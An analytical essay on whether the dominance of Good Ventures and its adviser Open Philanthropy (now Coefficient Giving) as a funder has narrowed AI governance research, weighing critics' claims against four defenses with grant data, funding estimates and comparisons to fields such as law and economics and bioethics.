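# Defenses of concentrated philanthropic funding in AI governance research

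## The narrowing charge and what an answer to it must show

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that affect how people develop and use artificial intelligence, and the study of them. One question researchers ask is whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would make a catastrophe less likely or would favor development in countries with lower safety standards. Much of the money for this research has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures takes its advice on grants from a separate organization, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Critics hold that dependence on a single funder has narrowed the field. Defenders have several replies, but the two sides often argue about different claims, because "narrower" can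 mean at least three things and implies a comparison with what the field would otherwise look like.

The definition above follows Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), which covers companies and other bodies as well as governments. Within this area, Open Philanthropy focused on transformative AI, meaning software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Such software need not be smarter than people. A few limited systems would qualify, in the worst case, if the United States and Russia used them to automate parts of their nuclear command and this accidentally led to a large war. Grantees did not have to share Open Philanthropy's focus. It was willing to fund work on more immediate problems, by people who never considered transformative AI, if its staff believed the work had a decent chance of improving how things turn out.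 The focus was a test that the funder applied to proposals, so a critic who calls the field narrow has to say whether the test or the people who passed it narrowed the field.

### How a grant travels

The organization began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own. Program officers each find, investigate and recommend grants in one area.

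Toner, who managed the grantmaking process in the early years, described it in *Our Grantmaking So Far*. A program officer heard of a person or project, or went looking for one, and after a first conversation asked senior colleagues for permission to express "strong interest". Only then did the officer and the applicant put serious time into the details. The officer wrote up the case, and senior program staff or the leadership signed off. Holden Karnofsky (2017), who then ran Open Philanthropy, reported in *Projects, People and Processes* that he and Tuna herself signed off on grants that year. Under their 50/40/10 rule, they wanted to understand and be excited by at least half of an officer's grants, and to be able to imagine the appeal of another 40 percent if they knew more. They would approve the remaining 10 percent even if they saw no case for them, provided the possible harm was manageable.

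Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes much the same route today. An investigation usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Senior staff and leadership then give conditional approval, and Coefficient Giving sends a formal recommendation to Good Ventures or another organization that holds the money. That organization does its own legal checks and decides whether to make the grant.

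That final decision hardly ever changes the outcome. In an earlier version of the same account, Open Philanthropy reported that it had made more than 3,500 formal recommendations and that its partners had funded over 99.5 percent of them. Most of the exceptions were cancelled at the grantee's request. The donors still have a say, because the percentage covers only the grants that staff chose to send, and staff know what each donor likes. Luke Muehlhauser of the AI governance and policy team, posting as lukeprog (2024), wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that Good Ventures and the other funders each have preferences and restrictions "we have to work around". According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, Tuna also chairs the board of the company that employs the grantmaking staff, and Moskovitz sits on it. The donors' wishes therefore have most of their effect early, on what staff think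 is worth investigating, and the final approval rate doesn't measure that effect.

### Three claims inside one charge

One part of the charge is that researchers study fewer questions than they otherwise would. The best-known version concerns policy staff more than scholars. Politico, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and that their network was pushing an AI apocalypse to the top of the agenda, "potentially boxing out other worries". *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes an institution to search public sources for signs of AI escaping human control, makes a similarly conditional claim about research. It warns that philanthropists in AI safety hold particular assumptions about the nature and timing of the risk,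 and that these could shape what such an institution monitors and how it presents its findings.

Any sameness in the questions could also come from the community itself rather than from its funders. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argued that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They contrast this community with the "AI ethics" researchers and activists who stress well-documented harms of present-day systems. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes the study to point to a risk of "epistemic monoculture". But the most prominent patron in the study's introduction is not Good Ventures but Sam Bankman-Fried, whose FTX Future Fund dissolved after his cryptocurrency exchange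 went bankrupt in 2022. If like-minded people find each other through forums and reading groups, some of the sameness would exist whoever paid, so the critic of Good Ventures has to show what its money added to it.

A separate claim, for which the evidence comes from the funder's side, is that the field includes fewer views even where the questions are the same. In November 2024, when another forum user asked, lukeprog confirmed that Good Ventures had indicated it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy on AI policy. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy, that Good Ventures funded plenty of work that engages with Republicans, and that his team recommended right-of-center projects to other donors. He said that good projects were scarce and that millions of dollars were available for them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, did not believe this.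 He replied in the same thread that the people who could do such work were mostly invisible to Open Philanthropy, partly because of its own earlier choices, and that Good Ventures' reluctance gave founders a strong reason to stay away from the political right. The two agree that the preference exists but disagree about whether it deprives the field of anything. This is hard to settle from outside because there are no rejected applications from groups that were never founded.

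The remaining claim is that people say less than they think. Habryka's best guess was that a grantee could criticize Open Philanthropy fairly safely, but that public criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz could very much influence whether a grant went through. He named no case. Others in the thread described a pressure that has little to do with donors. A commenter called titotal thought it not uncommon for people who privately consider the whole danger nonsense to say something diplomatic around effective altruists, whose movement gave rise to much of the field. Matthew Barnett, who leans skeptical himself, had not felt much of this pressure. He wrote that his arguments had "largely been ignored", but he did not think people had unfairly maligned or censored his views much. His case shows why candor needs separate treatment from the range of views, since a person may speak fairly freely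 in a field where almost nobody takes up what he says.

### Concentration and control

In this argument, people tend to confuse concentration, which is how much of the money comes from one source, with control, which is how far that source directs the work. A university department funded entirely by one government can choose all its own topics, while a company that pays for one report in a hundred may dictate every line of it.

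Concentration can in principle be measured, but people in a position to know disagree about the figure. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied 95 percent or more of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. lukeprog said this was untrue, particularly for his own team. Habryka then allowed that the share might be substantially lower in AI governance, but offered to bet that it was more than 90 percent for the organization as a whole. Neither gave a figure for governance. The mix has also shifted since. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 Stanford PACS interview, Tuna said that Coefficient Giving had directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all its causes.

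These numbers describe Good Ventures' share of what one adviser recommends, but the narrowing charge depends on its share of what the field receives. If, to use invented figures, the adviser steered 60 percent of the field's money and Good Ventures paid for 80 percent of what the adviser recommended, the foundation would account for 48 percent of the field's funding. The nearest thing to a count is *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset that one enthusiast compiled by hand for the years 2005 to mid-2026. Grants in it come almost entirely from philanthropy through 2020, with Open Philanthropy dominant, and large amounts of government money appear from 2023. Open Philanthropy's itemized grants come to about $177 million out of $764 million, under a quarter. Its annual totals, which the compiler keeps separate to avoid double counting, come to about $305 million. Neither figure isolates governance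 research, and much of the government money went to set up official safety institutes, which are not an obvious alternative source of funding for an independent scholar. The dataset supports the view that the field as a whole depended on one donor much more in 2019 than it does now, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true of governance research.

Control is harder to measure, and the evidence is mixed. Karnofsky wrote that once Open Philanthropy had judged an applicant's plans sensible, it tended to give support "with no strings attached", in case the plans changed. Coefficient Giving does not ask for formal written reports by default, although its staff usually check in every six months or so and investigate again before a renewal. Control over work in progress therefore seems light, but control over who gets to start seems stronger, since a program officer, senior staff and at one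 time the donor herself all had to agree.

Concentrated funding can narrow a field even when nobody exercises control. Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that a shortage of grantmaking staff had held back funding in his area too much, though he and his colleagues had also found surprisingly few excellent proposals ready to fund. Because Open Philanthropy was the largest funder in the area, its staff shortage affected the whole field, even though no one told a researcher to drop a topic. Favaloro's area was technical work, but the mechanism would be the same in governance. A defense that shows only that funders don't interfere does not address this problem.

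### The four defenses

The existence defense is that without this funder, most of the research would never have happened. If true, this could answer the claim about fewer questions and, to a lesser degree, the one about fewer views, since there would be few of either without the field. Open Philanthropy supplied the premise in 2020 when it observed that relatively few people in AI governance shared its focus, which was speculative and beyond most actors' planning horizon. The defense does not answer the claim about candor, because a researcher who owes her career to one donor may be even more careful about what she says of him.

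According to the freedom defense, the funder picks people and then leaves the questions, methods and conclusions to them. This is a reply about control. It could answer the claim about candor, and the claim about questions so far as grantees really do choose their own, but it cannot show that the range of views is wide, because a funder may give complete freedom to people who already agree with it. (Social scientists call this a selection effect.)

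The paid-dissent defense is that the funder has given money to people who reject its premises. According to lukeprog, Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who had major disagreements with it about fundamentals, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all. In 2023, Open Philanthropy also ran a contest for arguments that might change its mind, which drew 135 entries. If the dissenters are numerous and get more than token sums, this answers the claim about views. It only partly addresses candor, since disagreeing with a donor about AI is different from criticizing the donor.

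The last defense is that one person with authority can make bold bets, backing an odd project that a panel would reject. This could answer the claims about questions and views, but it doesn't answer the claim about candor. Giving one person that authority may even reduce candor, because applicants who depend on one person's judgment have reason to avoid offending that person.

### Narrower than what?

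Each of these defenses relies on a comparison, usually unstated. The existence defense compares the field as it is with a world in which Good Ventures never took an interest and nobody took its place. The bold-bets defense compares the current arrangement with one in which committees distribute the same money. In the committee model Karnofsky described, a funder assembles reviewers, each reviewer rates every proposal on set criteria, and a fixed formula turns the ratings into decisions, much as at the US National Institutes of Health. Critics mostly have a third comparison in mind, in which the same money comes from several independent funders.

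The funder itself has endorsed that last comparison. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published a few weeks before the funder took that name, called the funder's and Good Ventures' money "a concentrated share" of philanthropy in AI safety and said that other donors could correct the funder's blind spots. It said, for example, that the funder had been slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety work more valuable, and was glad that a smaller independent fund had been paying for some of that work in the meantime. It also reported that many of the funder's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. The year before, lukeprog had hoped for several funders on the scale of Good Ventures, with different strengths and strategies.

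Whether the funder narrowed the field depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty questions in AI governance deserve study. Researchers would study five of them without the funder and ten with it. With the same money, they would have studied eight if committees had distributed it and fourteen if four independent funders had. The existence defense is correct because ten is more than five, and the bold-bets defense is correct because ten is more than eight. The critic is also correct, because the field is four questions narrower than the same money could have made it, and evidence for the two defenses would not change that.

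Even the first comparison is less reliable than it looks, because grants draw researchers away from other topics as well as creating new posts. A scholar funded to study transformative AI might otherwise have studied facial recognition or hiring software. The range of questions could therefore grow while the share of researchers working on the older ones shrinks, and critics who worry about boxing out are worried about that share.

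The right-of-center groups are a real test case. Good Ventures' reluctance to fund them leaves them little worse off than if it did not exist, since they would not have had its money then either. They clearly lose out compared with a world of several funders of similar size, and Coefficient Giving more or less concedes this. It says some conservative groups that might do influential work on AI policy "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures", which is one of its reasons for wanting other donors. If committees reviewed the proposals, the result would depend on who appointed them. Reviewers who were picked by the donor and knew what it would not fund would probably leave the same gap. Reviewers who were free to decide for themselves might close it, but only if enough of them scored a conservative proposal highly, and lukeprog observed that most people in the field are personally left of center.

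## Would the field exist without its main funder?

The existence defense starts from neglectedness, which is how little money and attention a problem gets from others. Donors who want each dollar to do as much good as possible look for neglected problems, because once plenty of money has arrived somebody has probably paid for the best projects already. The argument has four steps:

1. Few other funders would pay for research on how to govern transformative AI.
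2. Without the main funder, most of that research would not have happened.
3. A field with a slant is better than no field.
4. The funder therefore widened inquiry into AI governance.

Only the claim about other funders can be checked against the record. The claim about what would have happened without the main funder is a guess, and the claim about slant is a value judgment. The defense also shifts from research on transformative AI to AI governance as a whole, and much of its appeal comes from that shift.

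### Who else was paying

The best evidence that few others would pay for this research is Luke Muehlhauser's 2020 account of Open Philanthropy's grants. He wrote that relatively few people in AI governance shared the focus on transformative AI, and that the others had understandable reasons: the problems lay beyond most planning horizons, might be intractable until later, and were perhaps impossible to forecast even in broad strokes. A ministry or company that has to justify its budget every year has little reason to pay for research like that. Open Philanthropy has an interest in finding its own cause neglected, but the record of its grants fits Muehlhauser's remark fairly well.

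Muehlhauser listed all 37 grants that Open Philanthropy made from 2015 to 2020 at least partly for their effect on AI governance, and guessed what share of each went to governance. He guessed over 90 percent for 22 grants, between 35 and 90 percent for four, and under 35 percent for the other 11. Those 11 went mostly to organizations with wider interests, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Future of Life Institute and the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. The list gives the recipients and dates but leaves the amounts to separate pages.

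The work started slowly, and 14 of the 22 grants mainly for governance date from 2020. Only four were made by the end of 2017, for Robin Hanson at George Mason University, Richard Danzig at the Center for a New American Security, Edward Parson and Richard Re at UCLA, and Allan Dafoe at Yale. Another grant in 2018 was for Dafoe at the Future of Humanity Institute, and in 2020 the institute received one for GovAI, its center for the governance of AI. If other donors had been competing to fund this work, one would expect more signs of it.

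The list also weakens the defense in one respect. Nine of the 22 grants went to four established American policy institutes: the Center for a New American Security, the Wilson Center, RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. These institutes would have existed without Open Philanthropy, and they might well have taken up AI as a security question once officials began asking about it. Without its funding, though, they would have been much less likely to choose projects for their relevance to a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

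Open Philanthropy was not the only funder, even on long-term questions. In December 2015, the year of the earliest grant on Muehlhauser's list, the Leverhulme Trust, a general research charity, gave £10 million for a research center at Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, described a ten-year project on the long-term opportunities and challenges of AI. Its partners included Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* gives the center's remit as "both short and long term". Spread evenly, the grant came to a modest $1.5 million a year for four universities and several disciplines, and governance was only part of the work.

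More funding was available for nearer-term questions. In January 2017 five donors set up the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund with $27 million. According to GeekWire, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network gave $10 million each, the Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the investor James Pallotta and the Hewlett Foundation gave $1 million each. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* describes a first round of grants on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, all of which researchers can study without believing that transformative AI will ever arrive.

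If "the field" means AI governance at large, the claim that few others would pay was false by 2017. Muehlhauser's remark that relatively few of the people working on AI governance shared Open Philanthropy's focus implies that most were being paid by someone else to work on other things. If "the field" means the governance of transformative AI, the claim holds up well, with Leverhulme as a partial exception.

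The narrow reading also has a weakness. When a funder's own criterion defines a field, the field will nearly always depend on that funder. A foundation that cared only about AI on fishing boats would soon be paying for most of the world's research on the subject, but nobody would credit it with rescuing AI governance. Transformative AI would matter far more, if it came, but its importance is a separate premise. Critics who doubt that premise have no reason to accept that a field built around transformative AI widened anything they care about.

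### What would have happened otherwise

The funder now makes the counterfactual claim itself. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that from 2015 the organization "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security, when very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about the risks. His main example is a training program for AI safety researchers now called MATS. When Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the program, $250,000 in 2019, it was a side project of some Stanford students, with five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. It now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year.

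The example does not quite support the defense. Plenty of donors can afford $250,000, but in 2019 few people had the job of hearing about some students and their summer program and taking them seriously. Open Philanthropy supplied that attention along with the money. Another donor with one or two well-informed staff could have done the same, though it is impossible to know whether one would have come forward.

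The closest thing to an experiment is the collapse in late 2022 of the FTX Future Fund, a large funder of work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy reported in early 2024 that the collapse had left a sizable funding gap. If other donors had been waiting to step in, the gap should have closed quickly, so this is some evidence for the defense. Some people did find replacement funding. In the comments on that report, a researcher who had lost an FTX grant described getting a smaller grant from another grantmaker, after which Open Philanthropy paid the rest of what it had approved. But the collapse removed only one of two big funders, so it is weaker evidence about how the field would have developed if neither had ever existed and smaller donors had grown up in their place.

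Another case from the same comments shows why the absence of other donors is weak evidence about what they would have done. In late 2022 and early 2023, Open Philanthropy was discussing a grant with a project when the project received $200,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money then came from Jaan Tallinn. Open Philanthropy later confirmed that it would support the project at the lower of the budgets under discussion, minus the $200,000. The commenter who raised the case at first accused Open Philanthropy of going back on a promise, but withdrew the accusation after learning the order of events. An Open Philanthropy employee agreed that subtracting all of another funder's gift after agreeing to fund something was not good practice.

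The other fund's money had in effect bought nothing for the project and had instead freed $200,000 for Open Philanthropy to spend on its own priorities, though nobody broke a promise. A funder that consistently favors neglected projects will tend to do this, because a project looks less neglected once someone else pays for part of it. Other donors who notice have a reason to stay out of the area, which then looks neglected to the large funder. Oliver Habryka described a rule he used to reduce this problem when he advised funders. If one funder thinks a project should have $300,000 and another thinks $500,000, each pays half of its own figure and the project gets $400,000, so the second donor's money still makes a difference.

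Without Open Philanthropy, the field would probably have started later and been smaller. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records substantial government money for AI safety from 2023, and it is hard to believe that nobody would have studied the governance of powerful AI once ministers were asking about it. On that view, Open Philanthropy's money started the field several years earlier. Those years mattered a lot, because governments that began asking questions in 2023 could turn to people who had already spent some time on them. But this is a smaller claim than that the field would not exist without its main funder, and it gives the funder less credit for everything that has happened since.

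### Is a slanted field better than none?

Research on a dangerous technology can do harm if policymakers act on it badly, even though most people would rather have slanted research than none. Open Philanthropy took this danger seriously in its planning. Muehlhauser called it "sign uncertainty", meaning that the funder often could not tell whether reaching a goal would be good or bad in the long run. He had met it more often in AI governance than in some other areas, such as technical AI research.

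He gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 60 percent chance of doing nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100, or 40 units. A second grant has the same 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, but a 40 percent chance of doing nothing and a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 40 − 20, or 20 units, which is half that of the first grant even though the second is twice as likely to help as to hurt.

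The same arithmetic applies to a whole field. A slanted field resembles the first grant if policymakers ignore it, since at worst it wastes money, and the second if they listen to it. The field could still be better than nothing, as it would be in Muehlhauser's example, but defenders have to argue for this, because it depends on how likely the slant is to mislead people and how much damage would follow.

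Defenders can fairly reply that the first priority Muehlhauser named for the governance grants was research into how AI might develop and which intermediate goals would help. Researchers who spend much of their time asking whether their own proposals would backfire are less likely to do harm than people who campaign for a fixed program. The field's slant would then lie mainly in its choice of subject. But Muehlhauser's list also included advocacy for goals the funder already favored, and advice and training for governments. A mistaken assumption would do the most damage in those activities.

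### Share and count

Even if critics and defenders agreed on all of this, the grants might still have drawn researchers away from older questions. A hypothetical example shows the difference between the number of projects on those questions and their share of the field.

Suppose ten projects study AI governance. One funder pays for eight, all on transformative AI, and other donors pay for two, on hiring software and facial recognition. If the funder's eight teams would leave the field without its money, only the other two projects would remain, and the funder would have taken nothing away from the older questions. But if three of the eight teams would have stayed in AI governance and studied other questions had the funder never approached them, its money has drawn three teams away from those questions.

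| | Projects on transformative AI | Projects on other questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the funder | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Without it, if all eight teams leave | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Without it, if three of them study other questions | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A comparison of the top and bottom rows shows that the funder doubled the size of the field and added a subject that nobody else was studying, but also cut the number of projects on other questions from five to two. Defenders are therefore right that the funder widened inquiry, and critics are also right that it drew people away from the questions they care about.

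An outside observer sees only the top row, in which other questions make up 20 percent of the field. That figure is the same whether the funder displaced three projects or none, so critics can't prove displacement by citing how lopsided the field is, nor can defenders disprove it by citing the field's size. Settling the matter would require knowing what the eight teams would have done otherwise, which someone could at least ask them.

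Judging from Muehlhauser's list, displacement seems most likely at the established institutes, where researchers already had posts and other topics to write about. It seems least likely for the scholarships that Open Philanthropy paid for in 2020, which could bring in people who had not yet chosen a field. Open Philanthropy was also willing to fund work on immediate questions, so a real grant, unlike the one in the example, could support the research that critics wanted more of.

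A funder's large share of a field can matter even if the funder displaced nobody. If a legislator's assistant has time to read five reports and only two exist, on hiring software and facial recognition, she will read both. If the funder then pays for eight more on transformative AI and she picks five of the ten at random, she will read on average one report on the older subjects and four on transformative AI. No researcher has changed topic, but the older subjects have lost half their readers. People worry about this effect in Washington, where attention is scarcer than research. Showing that the field would not exist without the funder does not address this worry, so a defender has to argue that transformative AI deserves four of the five reports.

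### Fields that one or two foundations built

Other fields have started with very few donors, and Open Philanthropy studied several of them while it was building its own work on AI. For *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Muehlhauser chose cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016. He found that the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, professorships and centers, often work. His cases also provide some evidence about what happens to a founder's influence afterward.

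Law and economics, which applies economic analysis to legal rules, is the closest parallel. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. The economist Friedrich Hayek arranged the Volker Fund money that brought Aaron Director, one of the field's founders, to Chicago. The law professor Henry Manne spread the field through seminars that taught economics to law professors and judges, and by 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended one. The John M. Olin Foundation, by far the field's largest funder for several decades, began paying for programs at elite law schools in the early 1980s. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt they had to keep up, and eight more opened Olin programs between 1986 and 1989.

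Law and economics diversified in one sense: law schools absorbed it into mainstream legal scholarship, and many of its practitioners lean left or have no political motive. The field as a whole still leans right. Critics of concentrated funding can't easily blame Olin for this, because the scholars who gave the field its character were at work some thirty years before Olin arrived. Olin mostly helped an existing outlook spread much further. The same may be true of funding in AI governance, where a community with strong views existed before most of the money arrived.

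Bioethics had several early funders. The Rockefeller Foundation backed the Hastings Center, the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown, and the National Endowment for the Humanities also contributed. Muehlhauser put the total at $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and had the impression that the field would have grown much more slowly without the foundations. The early bioethicists were more religious than doctors, more inclined to think in terms of duties, and more cautious about new treatments. Today's are probably more varied, and many are openly utilitarian. But courts and legislatures had already consulted the first generation, and the laws and rulings of that period still have an outsized effect. If AI governance follows that pattern, a slant in its early years could matter long after the field has found other donors, because governments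 are writing their first AI laws now.

A foundation can stay important to a field without being its only source of support, as in geriatric medicine. The specialty already had journals, textbooks and professional societies when the John A. Hartford Foundation turned to it in the early 1980s. By 2012 Hartford had made 560 grants in the area, worth $451 million. Muehlhauser thought that perhaps only the Veterans Administration, a government agency that researchers could also look to for support, had done more for the field's growth in the United States.

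American environmental groups went furthest in diversifying their funding. Foundations gave the first money to nearly all the groups founded in the 1960s and early 1970s. Muehlhauser quotes the political scientist Bosso, who says several depended heavily on this money "until they were compelled to diversify". The largest groups eventually got most of their money from individuals and small donors. The Sierra Club, which was much older, grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. An AI policy research center is unlikely to do the same, since few people pay an annual subscription for policy analysis.

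Cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology, which proposes to build objects atom by atom, are at the other extreme. Donors largely sustained both fields for decades, but neither became part of mainstream science. Muehlhauser suspected that hostility between these fields and neighboring scientists had slowed their growth, though he was very unsure how much it mattered. The fields' central ideas also may not work.

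Fields with few donors diversified when others had their own reasons to pay, rather than automatically. Law schools paid because they were competing with each other, and members paid because they worried about pollution. Muehlhauser warned that his impressions could easily be mistaken, and he had meant to spend less than ten hours on the history of the conservative legal movement, which includes law and economics. Most of his cases were also successes, so they are weak evidence of how often fields with one or two patrons fail to outgrow them. Still, they are evidence against claiming confidently either that a single patron's influence fades once a field is established or that a field with a single patron can never become varied.

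### An argument that expires

Whether a field is neglected changes over time. A donor who finds an empty field in 2015 has a good reason to enter it, but that reason weakens as other donors arrive. By itself, it can't justify paying for most of the field ten years later.

By late 2024, the field was no longer short of people who wanted to work on AI governance, but it was short of funders with time to read their applications. Open Philanthropy had issued an open call for such work that year, and in an October update to its *Request for proposals*, staff reported that strong applications had overwhelmed them. They raised the bar and warned that they would now turn down some proposals they would previously have taken further. The call also excluded governance work without major relevance to global catastrophe, so the extra applicants did not necessarily bring a wider range of questions.

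The funder's own statements have shifted in the same direction. In early 2024 Open Philanthropy wrote that it would like to see "a broader range of organizations and funders" in the area and was working to bring them in. In its October 2025 call for more funders, Coefficient Giving conceded that it had blind spots. It also argued that policy groups needed a wider base of donors to do their work well, and that total funding was still too small. It estimated that the projects it could recommend to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollars Good Ventures was spending on AI safety. If the funder's estimate is right, getting so much of its money from one donor was holding the field back considerably.

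The argument about policy groups bears most directly on governance. A malaria charity can do the same work with any donor's dollar, but in policy the source of the money affects who will listen. A group working on European policy, for example, benefits from donors who are visibly European. Many leading grantees also limit how much they accept from any one source. If a group wants a budget of $2 million but will take no more than half of its money from Good Ventures, and other donors give $600,000, it can accept only $600,000 from Good Ventures. It then has to manage on $1.2 million, even if Good Ventures is willing to give more. Each extra dollar from other donors would let it accept another from Good Ventures. The shortage of other donors limits such a group's growth, and a richer main funder would not help.

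How dominant the funder still is depends on which estimates of the field's size one trusts, including its own. In 2024 it thought that all philanthropy motivated by catastrophic risk from AI was probably under $200 million a year, of which more than $50 million would come from other donors it advised. In October 2025 it estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times what AI safety and security received in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security. The funder's two estimates for 2024 therefore differ by a factor of more than two, even though it is the organization best placed to know the size of the field. They may not cover quite the same work.

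The newest count is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, itself a grantmaking platform, updated on November 1. The bulletin's figures for 2025 add up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million, or 72 percent. The expected total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, including $1 billion, or 54 percent, from Coefficient Giving. However, that $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants in its two relevant public databases, plus three large AI grants that Manifund says are missing from them, total roughly $527 million. Using that figure instead lowers its share to about 38 percent, though this compares part of a year's grants from Coefficient Giving with what other funders expect to give in the full year.

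These percentages are rough. An earlier edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* estimated that $350 million would come from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, in 2026 by doubling a half-year figure. The November edition lowered the estimate to $200 million. Some money appears in more than one row. None of the totals covers governance alone, and the second-largest funder expected in 2026 is the OpenAI Foundation, whose AI safety program covers biological and cyber threats, model safety, and young people. A scholar who wants to study how governments should regulate AI companies may also prefer not to rely on a foundation that owns a large part of one. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving's share of expected giving in 2026 rises from 54 to 62 percent.

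More funders do not always mean more donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which used to spend only Tallinn's money, recommended about $63 million in its main round for 2026, including $29 million from Dustin Moskovitz. He is also among the backers of Lightcone Commons, a new funding round that Habryka announced in July. Different people now decide where some of Moskovitz's money goes, which may well broaden what it pays for, but researchers who worry about offending him have gained less than the list of funders suggests. The Astralis Foundation is a clearer addition. It pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and planned to reach about $100 million by the end of 2026. Its interests include governance work in Europe and cooperation with Asia.

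A defender can reply that the funder's continued dominance was not entirely its own choice. To bring its share of the 2025 total down to half on its own, Coefficient Giving would have had to cut its AI grants from $409 million to $157 million, the amount everyone else gave. That would have left the field less concentrated but with much less money, which hardly any critic is asking for. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a large share as a fault in itself. The funder earns credit for founding the field in 2015, but its record since then should be judged by whether it has made room for other donors, by matching their gifts and not offsetting them, and whether it pays for work that it would not have thought of itself.

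## What hands-off grantmaking leaves free and what it does not

A research center that would not exist without a donor may be free to write whatever it likes, as the freedom defense holds. There is some evidence that Open Philanthropy left most grantees alone during a grant, and most of them probably write what they believe. But the funder chose who got that freedom, and grantees may hold back if they think writing freely could lose them the next grant.

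### Seven points at which a funder can intervene

Hands-off grantmaking means choosing whom to fund and then staying out of the work. A funder can affect research by deciding who gets a grant, what they study and how, what they conclude, whether they publish, what else they say in public, and whether they get another grant. How much the grantee controls depends partly on the kind of grant. General support goes to an organization as a whole, while a project grant pays for a named piece of work. The table shows who normally decides each of these, though individual agreements vary.

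| Point of intervention | General support | Project grant |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of grantee | Funder | Funder |
| Question | Grantee | Both, in advance |
| Method | Grantee | Both in outline, grantee in detail |
| Conclusions | Grantee | Grantee, unless the project is to promote a policy |
| Publication | Grantee | Grantee, within the terms of the grant |
| Other public statements | Grantee | Grantee |
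| Renewal | Funder | Funder |

General support leaves much more to the grantee, but the funder still decides whether to make the grant and whether to renew it. Suppose a center has general support for three years. In the first year, its director can move two researchers from computer chips to liability law without asking anyone. By the third year, she has to wonder whether the funder cares about liability law when it considers renewal. A promise not to interfere during the grant doesn't help her with that. Longer grants do help, since a center that renews every three years faces the problem twice in six years, rather than the six times it would with annual renewals.

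The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford is a good example of how free a grantee can be. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Anders Sandberg, a researcher there, later wrote that this unrestricted money had left the institute free to expand its research as it thought best. Oxford's philosophy faculty was a bigger obstacle than the funder. It had little capacity to process new appointments and then froze hiring, so much of the larger grant went unspent. But Sandberg also described the foundation as "aligned with FHI's mission", and the institute had received the money partly because the funder already approved of its work.

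### The "no strings" principle

Holden Karnofsky gave the fullest argument for this kind of freedom in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. He argued that a funder should, when possible, support strong leaders "with no strings (or minimal strings) attached" rather than pay unremarkable people to carry out plans the funder likes. He reasoned that the people closest to a problem usually understand it best, so they should make the decisions. For the same reason, he wanted to trust his own staff with the strategy for their areas.

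The principle is as much about choosing grantees as about treating them well, because it offers freedom to people the funder has already judged to be strong leaders. In Karnofsky's ideal case, a trusted staff member with deep knowledge of the field is very excited about somebody's unusual approach. An applicant whose approach excites nobody on the staff never gets that freedom. Karnofsky knew this could produce an intellectual bubble, particularly because many staff were friends with people they might fund, and he accepted the risk.

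The current version of the text, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, omits the principle. Staff now write that they try to fund only grantees with "clear goals and legible outputs", and that they don't fund a project unless they are sure what success would look like. They also look for strong track records. The omission is weak evidence of a change in approach, because the new version is much shorter and Coefficient Giving still doesn't ask most grantees for formal reports.

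The demand for legible outputs could still affect which questions people study. A team that promises four reports on export controls can say what success would look like. A scholar who wants two years to work out whether everyone is asking the wrong questions about AI would find that harder, though such work is the most likely to widen the field. The outputs of the open-ended research that Muehlhauser put first in 2020 would also be hard to specify in advance. The effect depends largely on how strictly staff apply the rule.

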